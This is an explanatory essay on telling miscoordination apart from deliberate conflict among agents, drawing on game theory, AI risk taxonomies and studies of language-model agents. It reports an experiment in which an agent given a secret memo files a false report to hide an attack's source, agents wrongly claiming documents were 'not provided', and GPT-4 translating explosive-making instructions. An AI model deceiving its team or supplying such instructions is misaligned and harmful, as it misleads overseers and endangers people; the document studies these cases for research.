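# Telling miscoordination apart from deliberate conflict when agents fail to cooperate

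## Games, equilibria and the ways an interaction can fail

Two agents, whether people, firms, states or computer programs, can fail to cooperate through miscoordination or through deliberate conflict. In miscoordination, each party would have accepted the same better outcome, but their choices did not fit together. In deliberate conflict, at least one party knowingly chose to harm or block the other, as a means or as an end. Writers on AI risk define "conflict" differently, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Most work on telling the causes apart relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that such choices can produce outcomes that none of the players intended.

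Suppose two scheduling programs book rooms for different teams in the same office. Both teams need the large meeting room for two hours on Tuesday afternoon. The room is free from one o'clock to five, so there is time for both. The booking system refuses overlapping requests and allows new ones, but after five refusals it gives the room to somebody else for the afternoon. The two programs send overlapping requests five times, and both teams lose the room.

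Many things could have gone wrong. Perhaps each program followed a sensible rule about who goes first, but one rule favoured the larger team and the other favoured the team that had asked earlier. Perhaps each would have been content with two hours, but expected the other to grab the whole afternoon and tried to grab it first. Both programs may have held out for the one o'clock slot because both teams wanted it. One team may have been unable to meet late, but its program could not prove it. Perhaps the programs could have traded this week's early slot for next week's, but neither could commit to the deal. One program may have valued keeping the other team out. Or one program may have got the time zone wrong.

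AI agents get stuck in much this way. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave language models the Dining Philosophers problem, a standard exercise in computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits forever for the other. The philosophers in each run were copies of one model, acting at the same time and without talking. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, with three other models in between. A program that moved at random deadlocked in only 13%. The task doesn't reward philosophers for keeping their neighbours hungry, so hostility is an unlikely explanation.

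### Five small games

Game theorists describe a situation like this with a payoff table. One player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The cell where the choices meet holds two numbers, the row player's payoff and then the column player's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that payoffs express the players' own evaluations of what happens. This matters for the study of conflict because if a player enjoys the other's loss, the payoffs should include that enjoyment, and a table filled in with money or points may be wrong for that player.

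The simplest case is **pure coordination**. Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each must choose a side.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If u₁(a, b) is the row player's payoff when row plays a and column plays b, then (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and the same holds for the column player's alternatives to b. In a small table, we can find the equilibria by checking each cell. At Left–Left, a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium. The same is true of Right–Right. At Left–Right, either player could gain by switching alone, so that cell is not an equilibrium.

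The *Pareto frontier* consists of the outcomes from which no change can help one player without hurting another. Here it contains only the payoff pair (1, 1), which the players can reach in two ways. A *breakdown* is any outcome, whatever its cause, that leaves every player worse off than some other available outcome would, so every breakdown lies off the frontier.

In a pure coordination game, players fail only when their choices don't match. They rank all the outcomes identically, which makes this a *common-interest game*, and neither cares which option they choose as long as both choose the same one. Their only problem is *equilibrium selection*, which means settling on one of several equilibria.

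The **stag hunt** comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below are from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which used them to test AI models.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

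Stag–Stag and Hare–Hare are both equilibria, but only Stag–Stag is on the frontier. One hunter may go after the stag alone and get nothing. Or both may hunt hares and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each, even if each has correctly predicted the other's choice. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states, which can all end up worse off even when all of them would be happy to keep the status quo.

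In the **Battle of the Sexes**, which many authors now call Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Affonso's version has these payoffs:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria on the frontier, but the players disagree about which is better. This is a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players share some interests and differ on others. They fail to match, and get zero, if both insist on their favourite or both give way.

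The players can fail to coordinate even when neither is stubborn or confused. Suppose each randomises. The column player is willing to do so only if both concerts offer the same expected payoff, which requires 7p = 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that the row player picks Bach. This gives p = 10/17, and by the same reasoning the column player picks Stravinsky with probability 10/17. These strategies also form an equilibrium, but the players choose different concerts about 52% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 4.1, well below the 7 from agreeing to the other's concert.

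**Chicken** has two drivers heading straight for each other. Each can swerve or keep going. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The failure is a crash, which can happen even when both drivers want to avoid it. With these payoffs, going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives this as a case of miscoordination between rational agents, in which both drivers go straight because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

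In the **prisoner's dilemma** the players can cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not on the frontier. Even if both players understand the game perfectly, predict each other correctly and wish for the better outcome, they still end up with 1 each. Each has knowingly made the other worse off for its own gain, without any ill will.

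Performance in one of these games is a weak guide to performance in another. Affonso had 25 language models play 38 games. In the coordination games, they matched choices at fairly similar rates, between 62% and 85%. In games that reward selfish play, such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, once per condition, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Even so, a low cooperation rate need not come from an inability to coordinate.

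### Causes and remedies

The causes behind the lost meeting room call for different repairs.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible conventions | Each party follows a rule that would work if the other followed it too | A shared protocol |
| Fear of the other player | Each would cooperate if sure of the other, and takes the safe or aggressive option instead | Reassurance |
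| Incompatible demands | Each holds out for a different division of the gains | A fair-division rule |
| Private information or inability to commit | A party cannot show what it knows or wants, or cannot bind itself to a deal | Verification, of facts and of promises |
| Hostile preference | A party values the other's loss in itself, even at a cost to itself | Changed motives |
| Capability failure | A party cannot understand, work out or carry out the right action | Better skills |

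Gemini 2.5 Flash had deadlocked in 90% of runs. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari added a shared protocol to its instructions, with even-numbered philosophers reaching for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, it did not deadlock in any of 20 runs. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought deadlock to zero, while a single round left it at 87%, presumably because one exchange gives the agents no time to adjust to each other. The model and its goal stayed the same, which is good evidence that the deadlock came from how the agents' choices combined. However, simply telling the model to think about what the others would do cut deadlock to 5%, so part of the problem may have been that it did not do this unprompted, which is closer to a capability failure.

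*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models conflict caused by fear. Two sides play a stag hunt, and each suspects that the other may be a type that always attacks. If either side's suspicion is strong enough, both attack in the only equilibrium, even though both may prefer peace. Evidence that the other side is not the attacking type helps them, but a rule about who goes first does not.

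Private information and the inability to commit are distinct problems, though both concern what one party can credibly show another. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a seller who hides what a product is worth to them, which can prevent a sale that would have suited both sides. Their example of commitment inability is the prisoner's dilemma, where the players can each get a payoff of 3 if they have devices that make each cooperate if and only if the other's device would do the same. But Clifton warns that a greater ability to make commitments could also increase the risk that agents make incompatible ones. In chicken, for example, two drivers will crash if each locks the steering wheel without seeing that the other has done the same.

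Hostile preference is the hardest cause to repair from outside, because it changes what the parties have to gain from a settlement. If one party's only aim is to make the other's payoff as low as possible, no outcome exists that both prefer to fighting. Clifton thinks this extreme is unlikely. Milder spite still narrows the range of settlements a party would accept, which makes every other cause in the table more dangerous. Changing an AI system's motives may mean changing its training. For instance, selecting agents for how well they do relative to opponents can reward them for giving up some of their own score to lower someone else's.

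The term "deadlock" can cover failures that need different remedies. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also had the philosophers act one at a time, which removes the clash of simultaneous grabs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero, while Claude Opus 4.5's went from 55% to 60%, no real change with 20 runs in each condition. In the runs Claude failed, it spent about 36% of its actions waiting, against 11% for Gemini, and time ran out with nobody holding two forks and nobody putting one down, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. Taking turns prevents simultaneous grabs but doesn't help agents that wait too much, whether from poor skill or excessive caution.

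Sometimes the wrong remedy makes things worse. In disputes between states, threats can provoke a hostile response and concessions can invite further demands, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced a small version of the problem with learning agents. Each agent played cooperatively but switched to punishment when it detected defection by its partner, a sensible defence in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents then played a coin-collecting game with more than one fair way to share the gains, and were given different standards of fairness, one favouring the largest total and the other a more equal split. An agent mistook some moves that were fair by its partner's standard for defection and punished them. Cooperation improved significantly with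 agents that first checked for a difference in standards and could switch to another standard before punishing.

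## How miscoordination and conflict are defined in AI risk taxonomies

AI risk taxonomies disagree about what counts as miscoordination and what counts as conflict. Hammond et al. classify failures by what the agents want, while others classify them by which part of a system failed or by who controls the agents. The label therefore depends on the taxonomy in cases like that of Stastny et al., whose learning agents punished each other because they had different standards of fairness.

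### Sorting by incentives

Hammond classifies failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether their goals are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. If we want cooperation and don't get it, the failure is miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals only partly overlap. A third failure, collusion, is cooperation that we don't want, as when pricing programs keep prices high together. Hammond leaves out agents with completely opposed goals because they have nothing to cooperate on, since one can gain only at the other's expense.

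The definition of miscoordination requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win don't meet this requirement, but two teammates who care only about whether their team wins do. People rarely meet it, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point. However, a developer can give two AI agents exactly the same goal, which provides a clear best outcome for measuring how badly they miscoordinate.

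Conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. This covers wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing. This definition does not depend on what the agents believed or intended.

Hammond lists causes separately from failure modes, as seven "risk factors" that include private information, commitment problems and competitive pressures in training. The same factor can lead to different failures. Private information, for instance, can produce miscoordination between agents that share a goal and conflict between agents whose goals differ. Hammond also discusses incompetence under the risk factors rather than as a separate failure mode.

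Suppose two friends in the Battle of the Sexes each go to the other's favourite concert out of consideration, so they end up apart and get nothing. Oddly, this counts as "conflict" because their preferences differ. Hammond acknowledges using "conflict" broadly, and chose it over "cooperation failure" to keep this category distinct from miscoordination. But the cause may be the same in both categories, since Hammond lists incompatible strategies as a source of miscoordination and the existence of several incompatible solutions as a possible cause of conflict.

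The definition can also miss deliberate harm. If a victim pays a blackmailer, money only changes hands, and there may be no other outcome that would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The result can therefore lie on the Pareto frontier. Hammond gives coercion and extortion as examples of conflict, but the formal definition reliably covers only threats that fail and that the threatener then carries out, harming both sides.

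The full definition of conflict requires only that the agents' goals differ, not that this difference caused the failure to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short summary from February 2025, adds a causal claim by describing conflict as failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". The two friends do have different goals, but they ended up apart because each guessed wrong about the other.

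### The driving experiment

Hammond illustrates miscoordination with a simulated driving experiment. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on examples of driving rules. They trained one on US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. GPT-4 generated the examples from the two sets of rules, and people then reviewed them.

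In each run, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene to both drivers, and each chose an action such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. The drivers had not practiced together. A run counted as a failure if their moves clashed and blocked the ambulance.

The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The difference is much too large to be chance, and the natural explanation is that each rule works only if the other driver follows it too. But the untuned models lacked both the extra training and the conflicting rules, so fine-tuning might instead have made the models worse drivers in general. Pairing two US models, and two Indian ones, would have tested this, but Hammond reports no such runs. Hammond cautions that the set-up is simple and may not reflect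 real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering.

Calling this miscoordination also assumes that both models' only goal is to let the ambulance through. Fine-tuning may have given the US model something closer to a preference for the right-hand side, in which case the drivers would be playing a Battle of the Sexes and the same 31 failures would be conflict.

### Three hard cases

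Few real agents have identical goals, and Hammond allows miscoordination to include cases where goals are approximately the same. Two self-driving cars on one road might each gain a little from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but both would lose far more in a crash. However, it is unspecified how far goals can differ before a failure counts as conflict instead of miscoordination. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose a player's favourite concert is worth 10 and the other concert 10 − d, if they attend together. When both players randomise in equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability p = 10/(20 − d), and they mismatch with probability p² + (1 − p)². With d = 0, the game is pure coordination and they mismatch 50% of the time. With d = 3, as in Affonso's version, they mismatch about 52% of the time, so the difference in goals barely changes how often they fail.

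If a company gives five agents a shared goal and one of them, a saboteur, secretly pursues a different one, their failures to cooperate are miscoordination when judged by the official goal but conflict when judged by the agents' real goals. The exception is when the saboteur wants the exact opposite of what the team wants. Every outcome is then on the Pareto frontier, so nothing the saboteur does can count as conflict.

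In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) built a scenario of this kind. They had AI agents handle a security incident and gave one agent a private memo with instructions to cover up the source of the attack. Another agent held the only evidence of the true source. The agent with the memo received that evidence but still filed a false address. The researchers could class the scenario as mixed-motive because they wrote the memo, but an observer who saw only the official task would have thought the agents were a team.

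*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a misread coffee order. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order with the quantity "18" and the date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. The report treats this as miscoordination. By Hammond's definition it is conflict, because buyers and sellers have different interests and both would have been better off with the order right. If both firms wrote dates the same way and one agent simply misread the order, the cause would be incompetence, which is a risk factor in Hammond's scheme. The failure would still be conflict, because both firms would still be worse off than they could have been.

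### Other ways to sort failures

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on how to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems. It draws on international relations, game theory and machine learning. The agenda doesn't offer a full list of failures, but it explains conflict by its causes. One of its examples is preventive war, which Clifton clarified in a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's version. A state that expects to lose power relative to a rival may attack while it is still strong, because the rival cannot credibly promise to honour a settlement later. This can happen even if both states have complete information and can divide the stakes in any way. Knowing that the states have mixed motives would not be enough to identify this commitment problem.

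Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from records of language-model agents working in teams built with seven popular software frameworks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The latest version covers 1,642 recorded runs. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, so people can apply the categories consistently.

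According to Reid and colleagues, roughly a third of the failures in MAST arose between agents, such as when an agent failed to ask for clarification or withheld information. MAST deals with teams that work for one user, so it has no separate category for agents with rival interests, and "withheld" need not imply a motive. Cemri and colleagues point out that similar behaviour can have different root causes. For example, an agent may lack a fact because a teammate never passed it on, or because it ignored the teammate's message. An engineer can use MAST to find which part of the teamwork broke down, but it wasn't designed to distinguish a careless teammate from a hostile one.

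Reid and colleagues start with three tiers of governance: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. The tiers are useful for identifying who can act. A company can impose a message format on its own agents, but it needs an agreement with a supplier to impose one on the supplier's agents.

In the single-organisation tier, miscoordination means that one agent acts on a misunderstanding of what another knew or meant. The category carries over into the other two tiers, where agents may never have trained or worked together. "Strategic and incentive failures", such as deceptive bargaining, appear only when several organisations are involved. A misread order therefore remains miscoordination whether or not the two sides share interests, which is closer to sorting by cause. Reid and colleagues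 let an "organisation" be as small as a team, so rivals within a larger organisation, like the two teams that wanted the same meeting room, can count as separate organisations.

Researchers can also record incentives and failures separately. Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote 488 scenarios and labelled each as cooperative, mixed-motive or competitive. They then examined more than 2,500 runs and sorted the failures into 20 kinds, according to which part of the interaction had broken down. For instance, an agent might fail to contact a colleague who held a missing document, or might accept a claim without checking it. This shows which failures occur under which incentives without assuming that the incentives caused them.

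### The choice between incentives and causes

The best argument for sorting failures by incentives is that we can often do it before anything goes wrong. A designer knows what goals they gave their agents, and can learn a good deal about the agents' incentives from a contract or a set of payoffs. The cause of a failure is harder to establish. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents reporting that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. They warn that an outsider cannot tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without checking each agent's logs.

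Knowing whether agents' incentives align also helps a designer choose safeguards. If agents have identical preferences and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since it has no reason to lie and they have no reason to deviate. When their interests differ, an announcement may be a bluff. Hammond expects miscoordination to tend to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable. A developer who expects smarter agents to fix a cooperation failure therefore needs to know which kind of failure it is.

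But incentives are not always easy to observe, as with the agent that had the secret memo. Even when the incentives are known, researchers may classify the same situation differently. Shekkizhar and colleagues put contract negotiations under "competitive", although a buyer and a seller who can both gain from better terms have mixed motives in the game-theoretic sense.

Those negotiations also show that labelling a failure "conflict" does little to identify what to fix. In 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%), the parties filed matching contracts but left joint gains unrealised. All 73 are conflicts by Hammond's definition, even though each pair reached a deal. The agents may have hidden their priorities, in which case a trusted mediator might help, or they may not have looked hard enough for better terms, in which case they need better negotiating skills. Hammond also classifies GovSim as conflict.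 In that simulation, language models exhausted shared resources, but poor planning could have had the same effect.

Sorting failures by cause is better for deciding what to repair or whether anyone meant harm, though it is slower and less certain, and one failure may have several causes. Incentives are still useful evidence because they limit which causes are plausible. From here on, "common-interest" and "mixed-motive" describe the incentives, while "miscoordination", "deliberate conflict" and "capability failure" describe what went wrong. "Breakdown" keeps its earlier meaning, which is close to what Hammond means by "conflict" but also covers common-interest games.

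| Failure | Hammond's term | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with different yielding rules block an ambulance | Miscoordination | Miscoordination |
| Two friends each go to the other's favourite concert | Conflict | Miscoordination |
| A buyer and a supplier read the same coffee order differently | Conflict | Miscoordination |
| An agent misreads a clear order from another firm | Conflict, with incompetence as a risk factor | Capability failure |
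| An agent receives evidence and files a false report to hide it | Conflict | Deliberate conflict |
| Two negotiators sign a contract that both could have improved | Conflict | Breakdown, cause unknown |

Two parties have miscoordinated if each would have done its part in a better outcome had it been sure that the other would too. This is true of the two friends but not of players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would each defect even if sure the other would cooperate, so their mutual defection is deliberate conflict. A pre-emptive attack made out of fear is harder to classify, since the attacker might have kept the peace if sure that the other side would. It still counts as deliberate conflict because the attacker knowingly did harm, but a useful diagnosis must also mention the fear.

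Reid and colleagues use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying that AI systems have human-like intent. Similarly, an AI agent acts "knowingly" here if it had information that its action would harm or block the other party and used that information in choosing the action.

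## Why the outcome alone does not reveal the cause

An agent's choice depends on what it wants, what it expects others to do and how well it can reason. An observer usually sees only the choice, and many combinations of these can lead to the same one. A hunter who settles for a hare instead of joining a stag hunt may dislike the other hunter, or may only doubt that the other will turn up. Economists call this an *identification problem*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

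Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines selfish proposers, who care only about their own money, and fair-minded ones, who care equally about both players' payoffs. Each has one of three beliefs about the responder. With $100 to divide, their best offers are:

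| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer exactly half, including two who don't care about fairness at all.

### Four ways to miss each other

The same thing happens with failures to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, with the same payoffs as before (10 for a favourite concert together, 7 for the other). Both want company, but in the equilibrium where each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, they both insist on their favourites with probability (10/17)² = 100/289 and both give way with probability (7/17)² = 49/289. They therefore end up at different concerts with probability 149/289,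 which is the 52% mismatch rate from earlier.

Suppose nobody randomises. Ten people in every seventeen always insist on their own favourite concert, perhaps because they would rather hear it alone than go to the other one with company. The other seven always give way. If we pair a Bach lover and a Stravinsky lover at random for one evening, they miss each other with probability 149/289.

Or suppose that Ann and Ben each misread the payoff table and mistake the other's payoffs for their own. Ann thinks she prefers Stravinsky, and Ben thinks he prefers Bach. They randomise as before, but each now picks the other's actual favourite with probability 10/17. They still fail to coordinate with probability 149/289.

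Finally, suppose that each wants only to make the other's payoff as low as possible. Let p be the probability that Ann picks Bach. Ben will randomise only if Ann's expected payoff is the same whichever concert he picks, which requires 10p = 7(1 − p), so p = 7/17. By the same reasoning, Ben picks Stravinsky with probability 7/17. They again miss each other with probability 149/289. Both would prefer to be apart every evening, so they fail to coordinate whenever they meet.

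| Cause | Both at their own favourite | Both at the other's favourite | Apart in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends who randomise | 100/289 | 49/289 | 149/289 |
| Some people always insist, others always give way | 100/289 | 49/289 | 149/289 |
| Both misread the table | 49/289 | 100/289 | 149/289 |
| Each wants the other to lose | 49/289 | 100/289 | 149/289 |

An observer who records only whether Ann and Ben met can't tell these causes apart. If the observer also knew their real tastes, he or she could notice that Ann and Ben give way more often than they insist, but that pattern would fit both misreading and hostility.

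Ann's choices can look the same whether she is a friend or an enemy. If only Ann is hostile and Ben knows it, she picks Bach with probability 10/17 in equilibrium, as a friend would. Her probabilities have to keep Ben indifferent between the concerts, so they depend on his payoffs rather than hers. Her hostility changes how Ben plays, and he now picks Bach more often than Stravinsky.

Explanations that predict slightly different results are also hard to separate. Two players who don't understand the table and toss coins will miss each other 50% of the time. By a standard calculation, an observer would need about 8,000 evenings to reliably distinguish that rate from 52%. Counting how often each player picks their favourite would take only about 250 choices, because those rates are further apart, at 50% and 59%.

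Finding a model that fits the agents' behaviour also does little to reveal its cause. Game theorists often use *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players make mistakes but choose better options more often, and allow for each other's mistakes. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions, this model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game with a payoff table.

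### What more data adds

Watching the same pair over many evenings shows whether they have fixed habits or randomise. If both always insist, they will be apart every evening, and if one always insists and the other always gives way, they will meet every evening. If they randomise, they will meet on some evenings and not on others. Repetition also lets the players learn. Friends can start taking turns, and enemies can settle on separate concerts. If Ann sees her payoffs, she should soon notice that Stravinsky gives her 7 instead of 10. So if two players are still apart every evening after a long run, the most likely causes are stubbornness, hostility and an inability to learn.

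How each player responds to the other's last move can help narrow down the cause. Affonso measured how often language models cooperated after their opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. A stubborn concertgoer ignores the other's last move, while a friend who wants to meet may go wherever the other went last time. But if two friends start at different concerts and both do this, they swap places and miss each other every evening, which looks like hostility to anyone who sees only the results. An enemy who expects to be followed would also swap, so swapping alone does not distinguish the friend from the enemy.

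Asking Ann where she expects Ben to go would separate these two explanations, because the friend expects him to stay where he was and the enemy expects him to move. Manski similarly recommends collecting people's expectations as probabilities and combining them with their choices. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this for the ultimatum game with a large representative sample of Dutch people, and used the proposers' stated expectations to help estimate how much people dislike unequal splits. The method relies on honest answers, which an enemy may have reason not to give. An AI agent's written reasoning also provides evidence about its expectations, but has similar problems.

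A second game with different incentives can remove a motive. Suppose Ann and Ben play the corridor game, where neither player prefers one side to the other. Stubborn players have nothing to insist on, and mixing up whose payoffs are whose makes no difference. Hostile players would still try to block each other. If Ann and Ben learn to pass each other easily, general hostility becomes a poor explanation for their missed concerts, but stubbornness and misreading remain possible.

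The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma works in a similar way, because nobody can punish a defection there. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and then never in round ten, so its earlier cooperation seems to have depended on what the other player could still do. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may instead not apply the reasoning that favors defecting at the end. Behavior also depends on the game, since models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining.

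Even a complete record of behaviour would leave some ambiguity about its cause. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a set of goals plus a planner that turns goals into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. For example, a friendly Ann who plans well would behave exactly like a hostile Ann who always picks the worst option for her own aims. Observing more games would not distinguish the two, and neither would preferring the simpler explanation, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost no complexity.

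We reject the second Ann because we assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, but we cannot establish this from her behaviour alone. The assumption is safer for a friend choosing a concert than for an unfamiliar AI system whose competence is in question.

### What "deliberate" requires

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018) offers a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. Let a be the action and O the outcome. The agent intends to affect O if some alternative a′ satisfies

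E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it)],

where E[u] is the agent's expected payoff. In other words, once O is guaranteed, the agent has no further need for a. An agent may have several aims at once, so O can be part of a larger set of outcomes, but that set must contain nothing unnecessary. This keeps out by-products.

In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and Louis expects the bomb to kill them both. He intends Rufus's death, because he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway. He does not intend Sibella's, because he would still plant it if she were certain to die anyway.

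The scheduling programs that compete for a meeting room illustrate four kinds of harm. The last two columns show what happens if we guarantee the other team's loss, or if we give the program what it is trying to get for its own team.

| Harm | Example | Other team's loss guaranteed | Own team's needs already met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended as an end | Books the room and leaves it empty so that the other team can't meet | Stops | Continues |
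| Used as a means | Cancels the other team's booking to take its slot | Stops | Stops |
| Foreseen | Books the whole afternoon for a long meeting, knowing that the other team will have no room | Continues | Stops |
| Not foreseen | Sends a fifth overlapping request without knowing that both teams will then lose the room | Continues | Stops |

Both tests give the same result whether or not the program predicted the harm. To separate the two cases, we can give the program information about the harm before it acts. This changes nothing if the program had already predicted the harm, but may stop a program that had not.

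Conflict is deliberate when an agent seeks harm as an end or as a means. Harm that is foreseen but not sought is a borderline case, and some legal definitions of intent include side effects that are almost certain. A hostile motive isn't enough to make harm deliberate. In another of Halpern's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to cause it that way.

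Whether a harm is a means or a side effect depends on how we describe the situation. Halpern considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death if we model them as separate events, and intends both if we model them as one. The prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity. When a player defects against a cooperator, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 3. If the gain is taken from the other player's share, the harm is a means, and mutual defection counts as deliberate conflict. If defection changes the two payoffs separately, the harm is only foreseen.

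People can also be to blame for a failure that nobody intended. Halpern's measure of blame depends on how much an alternative action would have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, and on what the person would have given up by taking it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) extends this measure to groups. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake that will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so restraint would have seemed pointless and each has almost no individual blame. The group may still be very much to blame if its members could easily have agreed on fines, but not if they had no common language. The Shapley value, a formula for dividing a total among contributors, then divides the group's blame according to how much each member adds to the blame of the possible subgroups.

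If a free phone call would have guaranteed that Ann and Ben met, their joint blame for missing each other is 149/289, or about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by symmetry each carries half. Naumov (2018) argues in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* that an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. This gives a reason to excuse them both if they had no phone. Ann could have met Ben by going to the same concert, but she didn't know which one he had chosen.

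### Intention in language models

Some researchers avoid the word "intention" for language models because it has no agreed definition in that context, or because it invites people to treat the systems as human. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, respond with a definition that relies only on behaviour. Under their definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed.

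In one example, an agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it reliably reached the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin.

Halpern's account can also imply that an agent intends a lucky result it could not influence. Ward and colleagues correct this by requiring that an agent intend only what it believes its decision affects. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, provided the agent always adapts optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

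Real systems don't fully meet those conditions. When a user asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm more important relative to being helpful, so it may be wrong to infer from the test that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A good test therefore has to guarantee the outcome without giving the system other reasons to change its behavior.

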